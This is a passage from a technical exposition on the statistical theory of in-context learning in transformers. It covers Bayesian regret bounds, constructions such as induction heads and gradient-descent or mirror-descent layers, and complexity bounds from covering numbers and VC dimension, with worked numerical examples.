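Dividing by k bounds the average regret by log(1/π)/k. With a million equally likely tasks, the total regret is at most 19.9 bits, or 0.2 bits per prediction over a hundred predictions. The inequality holds for every sequence, even one that no task in the prior would plausibly generate, though the best task may then also fit badly. It bounds the average over all k predictions, so the error on the last prediction could be larger.

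The bound is infinite for coins with uniformly distributed biases, but we can calculate the regret directly. It is largest when every toss gives the same result. The Bayes predictor with a uniform prior assigns probability 1/(k+1) to a run of k heads, while a coin with bias 1 assigns it probability 1, so the regret is log(k+1). At k = 100 this is 6.7 bits, whereas the average excess loss over a predictor that uses the true bias is 2.7 bits. The regret per toss tends to zero as k grows, even on the worst sequence.

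Zhang and colleagues extend the result to a transformer trained on finite data by adding a multiple of the transformer's pretraining error. The log(1/π)/k term still shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but the pretraining error does not.

### What training can take over from the prompt

A language model has to learn grammar, facts and style as well as the task, which is more than it could learn from a short prompt. Jeon and colleagues distinguish between what a model can learn from training documents and what it has to learn from the prompt. In their setting, ψ is what all documents have in common, such as the distribution of coin biases, and θ is the task of one document. Given ψ, the tasks of different documents are independent.

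Consider an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n training documents of length T and now predicts the first k tokens of a new one, with k no larger than T. Its average excess loss over a predictor that knows the new task is at most

I(ψ; training documents) / (nk) + I(θ; first k tokens | ψ) / k

The factor 1/n arises because each further document adds, on average, no more information about ψ than any earlier one. The new document can therefore add at most 1/n of what the first n supplied. As n grows, this contribution usually vanishes, leaving only the information about θ that the learner would have to gather even if it knew ψ.

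Jeon and colleagues apply this to documents that come from a mixture of N transformers. Each document is generated by one of them, so θ is the choice of transformer. After enough training documents, the learner only has to work out which transformer generated the current document, and its average excess loss over k tokens is at most about log N / k. With a million transformers and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 0.02 bits per token.

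Learning a transformer's weights from a single document would take far more data. Jeon and colleagues prove an error bound for this case that grows with the number of weights times the depth, divided by the length of the document. A transformer with two layers, 100 possible tokens, an attention dimension of 100 and a context of 100 tokens has 40,000 weights, and the document would have to be longer than 180,000 tokens before the bound improved on uniform guessing. Both figures are upper limits, so the true requirements may be much closer together, but the comparison gives a plausible reason why a short prompt can be enough, which is that the prompt selects from a list that training has already supplied.

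The result applies to a perfect learner with the correct prior over ψ. The main theorems do not show that a transformer trained by gradient descent comes close to such a learner, although an appendix extends the analysis to other predictors.

### Several families of tasks

The log N bound assumes a finite list of tasks, but many real tasks come in families whose members vary continuously. For example, the points in a prompt might come from a linear function or from a member of a nonlinear family. The model must infer both the family and the function. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that uncertainty about the family disappears quickly, so the remaining difficulty is estimating the function within it.

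Suppose there are J families and the true one has prior probability π. For a wrong family, consider the log-likelihood ratio of each new label: the logarithm of its predictive density under the wrong family divided by its density under the true one, given the examples so far. The theorem assumes that

- every function in every family takes values between −c and c,
- each new example lowers this ratio by at least D on average, for every wrong family and whatever examples came before,
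- the ratio's fluctuations around its average have light enough tails, with a scale ν and a tail parameter b.

Then the average posterior variance after k examples is at most

minimax risk of the true family + 5c² { [(1−π)/π] e^(−Dk/2) + (J−1) e^(−rk) }

where r is the smallest value of D²/[8(ν² + bD/2)] over the wrong families, with each family's own D, ν and b.

The exponentials arise because evidence against the wrong families accumulates with each example. After k examples, the total log-likelihood ratio of a wrong family to the true one has an expected value of −Dk or lower. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms strays from its mean, bounds the probability that this ratio is −Dk/2 or higher by e^(−rk). With J−1 wrong families, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most (J−1)e^(−rk). Otherwise, every wrong family's likelihood is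 below e^(−Dk/2) times the true one's. Multiplying this factor by the prior odds against the true family, (1−π)/π, gives a bound on the posterior odds against it.

For example, if D = 0.5 and π = 0.1, the posterior odds in this favourable case fall below 0.01 after 28 examples. If π = 0.01, this takes 37 examples, so a family that is ten times rarer in training requires about nine more. The number of families also has little effect, because the required k grows only with the logarithm of J.

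No exponential factor applies to the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can guarantee over all functions in the family, given k examples. A predictor that knows a function is linear still has to estimate its slope from noisy points. The Bayes predictor for a family minimises average error rather than worst-case error, so its average error cannot exceed the minimax risk. For the family of all coins, the minimax squared error is 1/[4(1+√k)²]. At k = 10 this is 0.0144, slightly above the Bayes predictor's average of 0.0139 under a uniform prior.

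In a test with three families of functions of five variables, Wakayama and Suzuki compared a trained GPT-2-style transformer with the exact Bayes predictor and with an oracle that knew the family but not the function. The table gives squared errors for labels with a noise standard deviation of 0.1:

| Examples | Transformer | Bayes predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
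| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

After five examples, the wrong families together had 0.1 per cent of the posterior probability, yet the Bayes predictor's error was eight times the oracle's. A wrong family's predictions can be very different from the true family's, so a few misidentified prompts may dominate the average. The factor c² in the bound allows for this. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the two errors after five examples were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.314, but 0.25 of each was unavoidable label noise. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that about three examples were often enough to identify the task in their experiments. That estimate looks right for the simpler two-family mixture they tried first, but too low for this mixture.

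The assumption of a constant drift D also excludes cases where one family contains another. Suppose one family consists only of the fair coin, and the other of all coins with a uniform prior. If the true coin is fair, the larger family's estimate of the bias gradually approaches 1/2 and its predictions become almost as good as the true family's, so each new toss supplies less evidence against it. With equal prior probabilities, the larger family still has 11 per cent of the posterior after 50 heads in 100 tosses, and its weight falls only as 1/√k. The slow identification does no harm here, because by then both families predict heads with probability 1/2.

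Zhang and colleagues have a related result for prompts in which some example labels are wrong. The part of the error that comes from misidentifying the task falls exponentially in √k rather than k. The result requires any two tasks to differ by more than 2 log(1/c₀) per example, where c₀ is the smallest probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this threshold is at least 20.6 nats, which is large for a short example.

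### Why more training does not help

More training sequences can bring the model closer to the Bayes predictor, and Wakayama and Suzuki bound how fast this happens. The Bayes predictor's error does not change, because sequences from other tasks contain no information about a new task beyond the task distribution.

Two papers from 2026 work out how large that remaining error can be. Both write n for the prompt length, which is k here. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, study regression when the inputs lie on or near surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them. For a single surface of dimension d and functions of smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), there is a task distribution for which every learning rule has an expected squared error of at least a constant times

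k^(−2α/(2α+d))

This holds for any number of training tasks K, including zero, and even if the rule is given the task distribution. With several surfaces, the overall rate is the sum of the rates for each surface, each computed from the examples that fall on that surface and weighted by the surface's share of the inputs.

The proof builds functions that are hard to tell apart. It divides the surface into about h^(−d) patches of width h, and each task's function has a smooth bump of height h^α on each of a random selection of patches. Only about kh^d of the k examples fall on any one patch, and each carries a signal of squared size h^(2α), so the total evidence about one bump is of order kh^(2α+d). Choosing h = k^(−1/(2α+d)) keeps this evidence at a constant level, too low to decide reliably whether the bump is there. Any predictor therefore gets a fixed fraction of the patches wrong, which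 gives a squared error of about h^(2α), the rate above.

Training on other tasks does not help, because the bumps are drawn anew for each task. If we fix the training data, a trained model is a rule that maps prompts to predictions, and the bound applies to all such rules.

The lower bound falls much more slowly when the dimension d is large. With α = 1 and d = 1, it scales as k^(−2/3), so halving it takes 2.8 times as many examples. With d = 10, it scales as k^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many. Seo and Kim also prove that a suitable transformer trained on enough tasks reaches the same rate, so the lower bound has the right order.

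The other result, from *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026), concerns a model that is given k examples from an unknown distribution and must generate new ones. The paper measures the model's error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under this measure, the split of the error is only an inequality, and the Bayes predictor is optimal only to within a factor of two.

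In their setting, a task is a parameter with a fixed number of dimensions, and the distribution of the examples varies smoothly with that parameter. The Bayes predictor's error is then at most of order √(log k / k) for every task distribution. This rate is consistent with the information calculation above. The total information about the task grows like log k, so the average divergence per example is of order log k / k, and total variation is at most of order the square root of the divergence.

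For some task distributions, no generator can improve on this order, even given the distribution and unlimited training data and computing time. These distributions contain about log k slightly different hidden changes along a single coordinate of the task parameter.

Both lower bounds are for the worst-case task distribution, which may change with the prompt length k, so a given distribution may be easier at some or all prompt lengths. In an extreme example from Seo and Kim, every task is the zero function, and a model that always outputs zero makes no error. Coins with uniform biases also do better than the worst case for generation. Their average total variation error falls like 1/√k, without the logarithm, and is about 0.03 after a hundred tosses. For the coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, it falls exponentially.

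## Bounding the approximation error of a transformer

A transformer of a given size may be unable to compute the Bayes predictor. The approximation error A(F) is the gap in expected loss between the best transformer in the class F and the Bayes predictor. Searching every setting of the weights for the best one is infeasible, so researchers instead construct one setting that computes a good predictor from the prompt, then measure how much its expected loss exceeds that of the Bayes predictor. The best setting does at least as well, so this excess is an upper bound on A(F).

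The good predictor is usually a known statistical method, such as counting or least squares. Let M be the output of the transformer with the chosen weights, G the output of the method and B the Bayes prediction. Under squared loss,

√A(F) ≤ √E[(M − G)²] + √E[(G − B)²]

The first term on the right measures how accurately the weights implement the method, and the second comes from the method's Bayes gap. For example, if a transformer computes a coin's raw frequency h/k exactly, the first term is zero. For uniformly distributed biases, A(F) is then at most the raw frequency's Bayes gap, 1/[3k(k+2)].

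### Counting what followed

For a Markov chain of order one, a natural way to estimate the next token's distribution is to find earlier occurrences of the current token and count what followed them. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) gives weights with which two layers of attention compute this estimate. In the paper's training data, each sequence has its own transition matrix, whose rows are drawn uniformly from all probability distributions on the W tokens.

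Take the prompt A B C A B A C A, with W = 3. In the first layer, the attention scores depend only on relative position, and every token attends to the one before it. Each position then holds its own token and a copy of its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B | A | C | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | C | A | B | A | C |

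In the second layer, the last position compares its own token, A, with the stored predecessors. Positions 2, 5 and 7 match. Their tokens are B, B and C, so averaging them gives the raw transition frequencies from A, which are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

The match is perfect only in the limit of infinitely large weights. If a match scores c and a non-match scores 0, a match gets e^c times as much attention. The five non-matching positions receive 1.1 per cent of the attention when c = 5 and less than 0.01 per cent when c = 10. In general, non-matching positions receive at most a fraction k/(N e^c) of the attention, where N is the number of matches, so c has to grow only slightly faster than log k for this fraction to approach zero as k grows.

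The Bayes predictor adds one to each count:

probability that token j comes next = (count of j + 1) / (N + W)

For this prompt it gives 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. (If the first token is drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, it also carries a little information about the matrix, but this soon becomes negligible.) The raw frequencies, by contrast, assign zero probability to A coming next, so their expected cross-entropy loss is infinite and the construction taken literally gives no bound on A(F). Edelman and colleagues note that a linear adjustment to the output comes close to the Bayes loss in practice.

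A start token at the beginning of every sequence would correct the construction exactly. Adding one to each count is equivalent to averaging the N observed followers with W imaginary ones, one of each kind. The start token would therefore carry the uniform distribution, and the second layer would give it W times the attention it gives a match. Mixing in a fixed share of the uniform distribution would not be enough, because the right share, W/(N+W), shrinks as matches accumulate. A fixed share of 10 per cent adds 0.22 bits to the loss on this prompt.

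To predict a chain of order two, a transformer's attention must match pairs of tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that models with a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights per layer, did no better than an order-one predictor, while models with three heads came close to the Bayes loss. The single-head models may have failed because A(F) is large or because training was unsuccessful. Kong and colleagues use a kernel estimator, which gives weight to similar contexts as well as exact matches.

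### Averaging examples into a histogram

For prompts of independent input–label pairs, whose order does not matter, Wakayama and Suzuki fix every attention weight at 1/k. Their model is

M(prompt) = ρ( (1/k) Σ φ(x_i, y_i), x )

where x is the new input. The encoder φ turns each example into m non-negative features that add up to one, and the decoder ρ turns the averaged features and x into a prediction. Both are feed-forward networks.

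We can see where the error m^(−2α/d) comes from by treating each example as a point in d dimensions, with one dimension for the label and the rest for the input. Suppose all examples lie in a region of width one, which we divide into m cubes of side δ. Filling the region takes about δ^(−d) cubes, so δ is about m^(−1/d). Let feature j be 1 if the example falls in cube j and 0 otherwise. The average of the features over the examples is then a histogram of the share of examples in each cube.

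The histogram loses the exact position of each example within its cube. Moving an example to the centre of its cube shifts it by at most √d·δ. The effect on the prediction depends on how smooth the Bayes predictor is. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that, for the same new input,

|B(u_1, …, u_k) − B(u′_1, …, u′_k)| ≤ L · (1/k) Σ |u_i − u′_i|^α

where u_i is the i-th example, u′_i is its shifted version, L is a constant and α is at most 1. Moving every example to its centre then changes the prediction by at most L(√d·δ)^α, which is of order m^(−α/d). Squaring this gives m^(−2α/d). There is no other loss, because the histogram and k determine the rounded examples up to their order, which the Bayes predictor ignores.

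A histogram with sharp edges jumps when an example crosses between cubes, and a continuous network cannot reproduce the jump. Wakayama and Suzuki blur the edges, so that an example near a boundary counts partly towards the neighbouring cubes. This moves the example's weight by a distance of order δ and adds an error of the same order as before. They also extend the decoder smoothly to averages that no set of k examples could produce. An encoder with about log m layers and m log m weights is then enough.

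To halve the bound on the squared error, m must grow by a factor of 2^(d/2α). With α = 1, this factor is 2 for d = 2 and 8 for d = 6, the value of d in Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments. For d = 1,024, the width of the transformer that Hao and colleagues trained, the factor is 2^512. The rate is useless when d is this large, unless the examples lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. However, the rate does not get worse as the prompt gets longer, whereas it would for a network that treated the whole prompt as a single input with kd coordinates.

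The derivation has a gap, because the decoder also needs k as an input. One head in one toss and ten heads in ten tosses give the same histogram, but for uniformly distributed biases the Bayes predictions are 2/3 and 11/12. A decoder that receives only the histogram must be wrong by at least 1/8 in one of these cases, however large m is. Regression with noisy labels has the same problem. Wakayama and Suzuki's lemma builds a decoder for a given k, but their model uses the same decoder at every length, without k as an input. Strictly, the rate holds for a fixed prompt length. Including a start token in the average would also close the gap, since the token's share, 1/(k+1), determines k.

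The smoothness condition requires that changing one example changes the prediction by at most about L/k. Coins with uniformly distributed biases satisfy it, because changing the result of one toss changes the prediction by 1/(k+2). Coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 violate it, because after equal numbers of heads and tails the prediction is 1/2, but changing one tail to a head raises it to 0.76, regardless of the prompt's length. At k = 100, L would have to be at least 26. Such ties become exponentially rare as k grows, and Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the condition needs to hold only with high probability. They argue that it holds in this sense, with α = 1, for linear regression and two similar families, given Gaussian noise, a well-behaved prior and sufficiently varied inputs.

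The construction also needs exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint probability. Then averaging any model's predictions over all orderings of the examples never raises its expected squared error, so a model can ignore order without losing accuracy. This is not true for a Markov chain, where ignoring order can greatly increase the error. For example, the prompts ABABABAB and AAAABBBB have the same histogram, but the Bayes probability that A comes next is 4/5 for the first and 1/5 for the second. A first layer that stores each token's predecessor would solve this by letting the model use a histogram of pairs. That histogram has W² entries, while attention that matches the current token needs only W. Order can also matter if someone chooses the inputs adaptively or if the task drifts within the prompt.

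### Layers as steps of an algorithm

Other constructions use each layer to improve on the previous layer's answer. Suppose the task is a linear function with unknown coefficients w. Gradient descent on the squared error over the prompt's examples repeats the step

w ← w + η · (1/k) Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

where η is the step size. The update is a weighted sum of the inputs x_i, and each weight comes from comparing one example with the current guess. Attention computes sums of this kind, so one layer can perform one step. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, use a variant of attention that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones as they are, instead of the usual exponential weights. With this variant, one head can handle the positive errors y_i − w·x_i and another the negative ones.

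For example, the least-squares line through the origin for a prompt with the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) has slope 1.6. With η = 0.2 and a starting slope of zero, successive layers produce slopes of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, so each layer halves the remaining distance to 1.6.

Each layer starts from the previous layer's approximate output, so errors could compound. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth convex losses, the error grows only linearly with the number of gradient descent steps, and that the transformer needs just one more layer than there are steps. The proof relies on the stability of gradient descent on these losses. Their constructions cover ridge regression, logistic regression and the Lasso, among other methods.

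Hao and colleagues apply a similar idea to hidden Markov models. About log ℓ lower layers collect a window of ℓ recent tokens. A further u layers use the prompt's example sequences to estimate how the next token depends on that window. Their error is proportional to exp(−μu/(2ℓ)), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the windows' average covariance matrix and measures how evenly the examples cover the possible windows.

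The error falls exponentially in u, but possibly very slowly. Hao and colleagues code each token as a one-hot vector, so its coordinates add up to one. This makes μ zero for windows of two or more tokens, and the bound infinite. Dropping one redundant coordinate per token avoids the problem, but μ is still at most about 1/W. Halving the error then takes at least 1.4ℓW layers, or more than 400,000 for W = 30,000 and ℓ = 10, so the theorem is informative only for small vocabularies.

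### Mirror descent for a latent mixture

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, study sequences in which the model has to infer which earlier tokens matter. To produce each token, the generator picks a lag g between 1 and r with probability λ_g, looks back g tokens, and draws from that token's row of a transition matrix π. All sequences share π, so a model can store it in its weights. The lag probabilities λ are new for each sequence, so the model has to infer them from the sequence itself.

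The Bayes predictor averages the r relevant rows of π, weighting them by the posterior mean of λ. That mean has no closed formula, so D'Angelo and Flammarion approximate it with mirror descent, a version of gradient descent suited to probabilities. At each step it multiplies every λ_g by the exponential of η times its gradient, then rescales the results to add up to one. Starting from equal probabilities, one step gives

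λ_g proportional to exp(β × average responsibility of lag g)

A lag's responsibility for a token is the probability that the lag produced the token, assuming all lags were equally likely beforehand. Here, β is a rescaled step size.

A three-layer transformer can compute this estimate:

1. In the first layer, the attention scores are the logarithms of entries of π, limited to the last r positions. The usual exponential weighting turns them into the responsibilities, which the layer stores by lag.
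2. The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer uses these averages, multiplied by β, as attention scores for the last r tokens. Its attention weights are the estimated λ_g, and the output matrix applies π.

The layers carry out the step exactly in the limit of large weights, so the approximation error comes from the difference between one step and the posterior mean. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that with η = 1/(r+1) the two agree to first order when the evidence is weak. To see what happens with stronger evidence, suppose there are two lags and each token reveals which one produced it. Estimating λ_1 is then the same problem as estimating a coin's bias:

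| Tokens produced by lag 1 | Posterior mean of λ_1 | One step with η = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.667 | 0.661 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.667 | 0.791 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.745 | 1.000 |

D'Angelo and Flammarion show that the step size should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k. This prevents the extreme answer in the last row but does not remove the error. For example, a step size that gives the right answer for 75 tokens in 100 gives 0.85 instead of 0.89 for 90 in 100. More steps help at first, but at convergence they give the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is 0.75 for 3 tokens in 4. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's experiments, stopping early came much closer to the posterior mean.

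### The Bayesian and algorithmic readings

These results suggest that a trained model can be described as approximating a posterior average (the Bayesian reading) or as running an estimator such as counting or gradient descent (the algorithmic reading). Both can be true, because the first describes the model's outputs and the second describes how it computes them.

In some settings the two readings predict identical outputs. Adding one to each count gives the posterior mean when the rows of the transition matrix are uniformly distributed. For linear functions whose coefficients have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and whose labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus σ²/τ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. With equal variances, the slope for the two examples above is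 1.33 rather than 1.6, and gradient descent on the penalised loss converges to it. Behavioural tests of whether a model is Bayesian compare outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two readings here.

The readings differ when the algorithm only approximates the posterior mean. D'Angelo and Flammarion's trained three-layer networks performed like one step of mirror descent even on long sequences, where one step is clearly worse than the Bayes predictor, so the algorithmic reading predicts their errors better. A model can also look Bayesian by accident. In the slope example, ordinary gradient descent does not use the prior, yet it gives 1.2 after two steps and 1.4 after three, on either side of the Bayesian 1.33.

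Bai and colleagues study linear regression tasks with a noise standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The Bayes predictor averages over the two noise levels, whereas their construction fits ridge regressions with different penalties to some of the examples and selects the one with the lowest error on the rest. Once the prompt makes the noise level clear, both methods give nearly the same predictions. A single transformer trained on both noise levels came close to the Bayes error on each with 20 examples, while models trained on only one level did worse on the other.

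### Whether training finds the weights

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never reach them. This is the main objection to using constructions to explain trained models. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem assumes an empirical risk minimiser, so it does not address this objection. Bai and colleagues prove that polynomially many training sequences are enough, but this result comes from a generalisation bound, which concerns the amount of data and not how training proceeds.

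Edelman and colleagues go further for the counting construction, but in a much simpler model with one matrix that scores matches between tokens, one weight for each relative position, and no exponential weighting. All the weights start equal. They prove that the first gradient step makes the matrix score matches between identical tokens highest, as the second layer requires, but leaves the current token with the largest positional weight. The previous position has the largest weight only after the second step. Two steps are enough to reach the counting solution if the learning rates are suitable and the second step uses specially chosen sequences. The proof also replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss.

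Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved similarly in experiments. They first learned to predict from how often each token had appeared in the prompt, stopped improving for a long time, then improved abruptly and came close to the Bayes loss. By the end of training, their attention patterns matched the construction. The transformers also showed a useless side effect that the theory predicts, a temporary tendency to attend an odd number of tokens back. One-layer networks never learned the solution. Training was much faster on sequences whose token frequencies carried no information, so learning the simpler strategy probably delays learning the better one.

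These results do not show how limited training data affects performance. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data and do not test how the model performs under a different prior.

The evidence for mirror descent is only experimental. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks for 500,000 steps, and the networks matched the construction's accuracy across sequence lengths. The attention patterns were also similar, and the first layer of a trained network had learned a close copy of π. The training set-up favoured this outcome because it used squared error instead of cross-entropy and scored only the last token, so a single step size could suit every prediction. Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that the networks carry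 out those steps.

There is less evidence about the inner workings of the other models. Wakayama and Suzuki trained GPT-2-style transformers with ordinary attention, and after 200,000 steps the Bayes gap was below 0.01. The regression coefficients implied by the outputs also followed those of the Bayes predictor. Neither result shows that the networks build a histogram. In a 16-layer transformer, Hao and colleagues could identify the hidden state from earlier layers than they could identify the task. Attention in the upper layers also depended less on token positions. This order fits their construction, but it would also fit many other computations.

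A bound can apply to a trained network without a theory of how training works, because proofs for the empirical risk minimiser typically use only the fact that its average training loss is no higher than that of the constructed weights. For a small model, one can check this condition for the trained network by writing out the constructed weights, running them on the training data and comparing the two losses. If the trained network's loss is higher, the bound increases in proportion to the difference.

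## Bounding the complexity term

The complexity term C(F, n, T) accounts for the risk of choosing a predictor that fits the training sequences well only by luck. The simplest way to bound it is to count the predictors in the class, and most other methods extend that count to classes with infinitely many members.

### Finite classes

Suppose each of n independent training sequences supplies one prompt and the token that follows it. Let p be the Bayes predictor, and let F be a finite class of |F| predictors that includes p. Under log loss, the empirical risk minimiser is the member of F that assigns the highest joint probability to the n next tokens. A poor predictor q can be chosen over p only if the ratio of the joint probability q assigns to the one p assigns is at least one.

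To see how unlikely this is, take the square root of the ratio. For a single sequence, its expected value is

ρ = E[Σ √(p(w) q(w))]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the average is over prompts. This is 1 if q equals p, and otherwise less than 1. Because the sequences are independent, the expected value for all n of them is ρ^n, which is at most e^(−n(1−ρ)). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean a reaches 1 with probability at most a, so e^(−n(1−ρ)) also bounds the probability that q beats p. Adding these probabilities over the whole class shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every predictor that beats p has

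1 − ρ ≤ log(|F|/δ) / n

The quantity 1−ρ measures how far q is from p. If p never gives a token more than e^S times the probability that q gives it, then KL(p‖q) is at most 2(2+S)(1−ρ). The bound for the empirical risk minimiser is therefore

excess risk ≤ 2(2+S) · log(|F|/δ) / n

A slower bound needs fewer assumptions. It applies to any loss whose values span a range of at most R, and p does not have to be in the class. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between each member's training loss and its expected loss, as in the formula for classifiers from Zhao's monograph. The minimiser could look better than it is while the best member looks worse, so the gap counts twice:

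excess risk over the best member ≤ R √{2 log(2|F|/δ) / n}

### What earns the faster rate

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51 or 0.49. A learner needs roughly 10,000 tosses to find out which under any loss function, because the standard deviation of the observed frequency has to shrink to about 0.005. The loss from a wrong answer, however, depends on the loss function. If the loss is the share of wrong guesses, guessing tails when the probability of heads is 0.51 adds 0.02 to the expected loss per toss. Under log loss, predicting with 0.49 instead of 0.51 adds only 0.0008 nats per toss.

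A learner needs about 1/γ² tosses to tell a coin with bias 1/2 + γ from one with bias 1/2 − γ. After n tosses, it may still confuse biases that differ by about 1/√n. This confusion adds about 1/√n to its rate of wrong guesses, but only about 1/n to its log loss per toss.

The general requirement, often called the Bernstein condition, is that the variance of a predictor's excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. A predictor only slightly worse than the reference then has similar losses on most data, so chance is unlikely to hide the difference. With the two coins, the excess log loss has a variance of 0.0016, twice its mean. If the loss counts wrong guesses instead, the variance stays close to 1 however small γ is.

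Log loss meets the condition when the reference is the true distribution of the next token given the prompt and the log ratios are bounded by S. Squared loss meets it when the reference is the Bayes predictor and all values are bounded, which is why the rate in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap has no square root.

The faster rate can still hold when the class does not contain the true distribution. Kong and colleagues use an inequality of this kind, but the approximation error then appears in the bound multiplied by a constant. They also clip the network's outputs to between −M and M before converting them to probabilities. This keeps every log ratio below 4M, and their complexity term is proportional to M for the same reason that the finite-class bound grows with S.

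### A million 8-bit weights

A network with one million weights of 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so log|F| is about 5.5 million. With 100 million independent sequences, log|F|/n is about 0.055.

To turn this ratio into a bound, suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 words and every predictor gives each word a probability of at least e^(−12), about a fifth of its probability under uniform guessing. Then S and R are both at most 12. The faster bound is 1.6 nats and the slower is 4.0 nats, compared with a loss of 10.3 nats for uniform guessing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 nats would take about 1.6 billion sequences at the faster rate and 160 billion at the slower one.

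The value of log|F| depends on both the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one. Going from 8 to 16 bits per weight doubles it, and a model with a billion 8-bit weights would need 100 billion sequences to keep the ratio log|F|/n at 0.055. Here n counts independent sequences, and whether individual tokens can also count is a separate question.

### Covering numbers

With real-valued weights, the class is infinite, but many of its members make nearly the same predictions. An ε-cover is a finite set of predictors such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. One can apply the finite-class bound to the cover and then add a term proportional to ε for the error from replacing each predictor with a nearby one in the cover.

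One example is the class of coin predictors (h+a)/(k+2a), where a can be any number from 0.5 to 2. The Bayes predictor for uniformly distributed biases has a = 1. Changing a changes the prediction by at most a quarter as much, whatever the prompt. Nineteen values of a, spaced 0.08 apart, are therefore enough to put every predictor in the class within 0.01 of one of them. A cover ten times finer needs 188 values, which raises the logarithm of the covering number only from 2.9 to 5.2. Neither number of values depends on the prompt's length.

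For a network with D weights, a grid over the weights gives a cover of the same kind. If each weight lies between −B and B, and a small change in the weights changes the output by at most Λ times as much, then log N(ε) is of order D log(BΛ/ε). The factor log(BΛ/ε) is in effect the number of nats needed to write down each weight to finite precision.

Kong and colleagues prove a bound of this form for transformers with softmax attention. The bound does not depend explicitly on document length, because attention weights sum to one however many tokens they cover. It does depend on length indirectly, since their approximation result requires B to be at least 9 log²T, but this adds only a multiple of log log T.

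Depth increases the complexity term much more. An error in one layer can grow in the next, so Λ can be enormous. Kong and colleagues' formula gives about 50,000 nats per weight for a transformer with 12 blocks, 12 attention heads per block, one hidden layer of 3,072 units in each feed-forward part, and all weights between −1 and 1. An 8-bit weight has only 5.5 nats. The training set would have to contain about 50,000 sequences per weight before log N(ε)/n fell to one. The bound is this large because the cover has to allow for every setting of the weights within the limits, including settings that amplify errors far more than a trained network would. This factor disappears from their final rates, where the depth grows only logarithmically.

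A good complexity term also cannot make up for slow approximation. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, study regression on sequences that sample a smooth curve more or less finely. Their measure of the class's richness does not grow with sequence length. Even so, their bound on the root-mean-square error falls only as

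(log log n / log n)^(β/(d+2))

where d is the dimension of a token and β measures the smoothness of the target. With β = d = 1 and ignoring log log n, halving the bound means raising n to its eighth power, for example from a million sequences to 10^48. The network has to grow very quickly to reduce the approximation error, and that uses up almost all of the benefit of more data.

### VC dimension and softmax attention

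The VC dimension of a class of yes–no classifiers is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it is v, the class can produce at most (n/v)^v patterns on n inputs, up to constants, even if it has infinitely many members. The logarithm of this number can then replace log|F|, without any limit on the size of the weights.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, find the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention, which looks only at the position with the highest score and averages if several positions tie. For L layers, D weights and inputs of length T, it is at most of order

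L D log(TD)

and some architecture reaches order L D log(TD/L).

The upper bound comes from counting the combinations of signs that a set of polynomials in the network's weights can have. Once we fix which position scores higher in each attention comparison and which feed-forward units are active, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The comparisons also depend on the signs of polynomials. A classical theorem limits the number of sign combinations, and hence the number of patterns of answers the network can produce. Each attention head compares about T² pairs of positions for each of T queries. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of polynomials, so these T³ comparisons contribute only a factor of order log T.

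Yang and colleagues obtain the lower bound by building a network that uses its input as a lookup table. With T = 1,025, the first 1,024 positions can list every pattern of ten yes-no answers, so a weight that stores the address of one position determines ten answers. Repeating the lookup in every layer, with weights that pack several addresses into one real number, gives the factor L D log T.

The counting argument fails for softmax attention because exponentials are not polynomials. Softmax can also reproduce the sigmoid units of older networks, whose VC dimension is much harder to bound. The best upper bound that Yang and colleagues know of for softmax transformers grows as a power of T, not as log T. Kong and colleagues avoid VC dimension for this reason. If the weights are bounded, the exponentials can change only at a limited rate, so a cover is enough. A cover also suits their purpose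 better, because log loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not only on which answer is ranked first.

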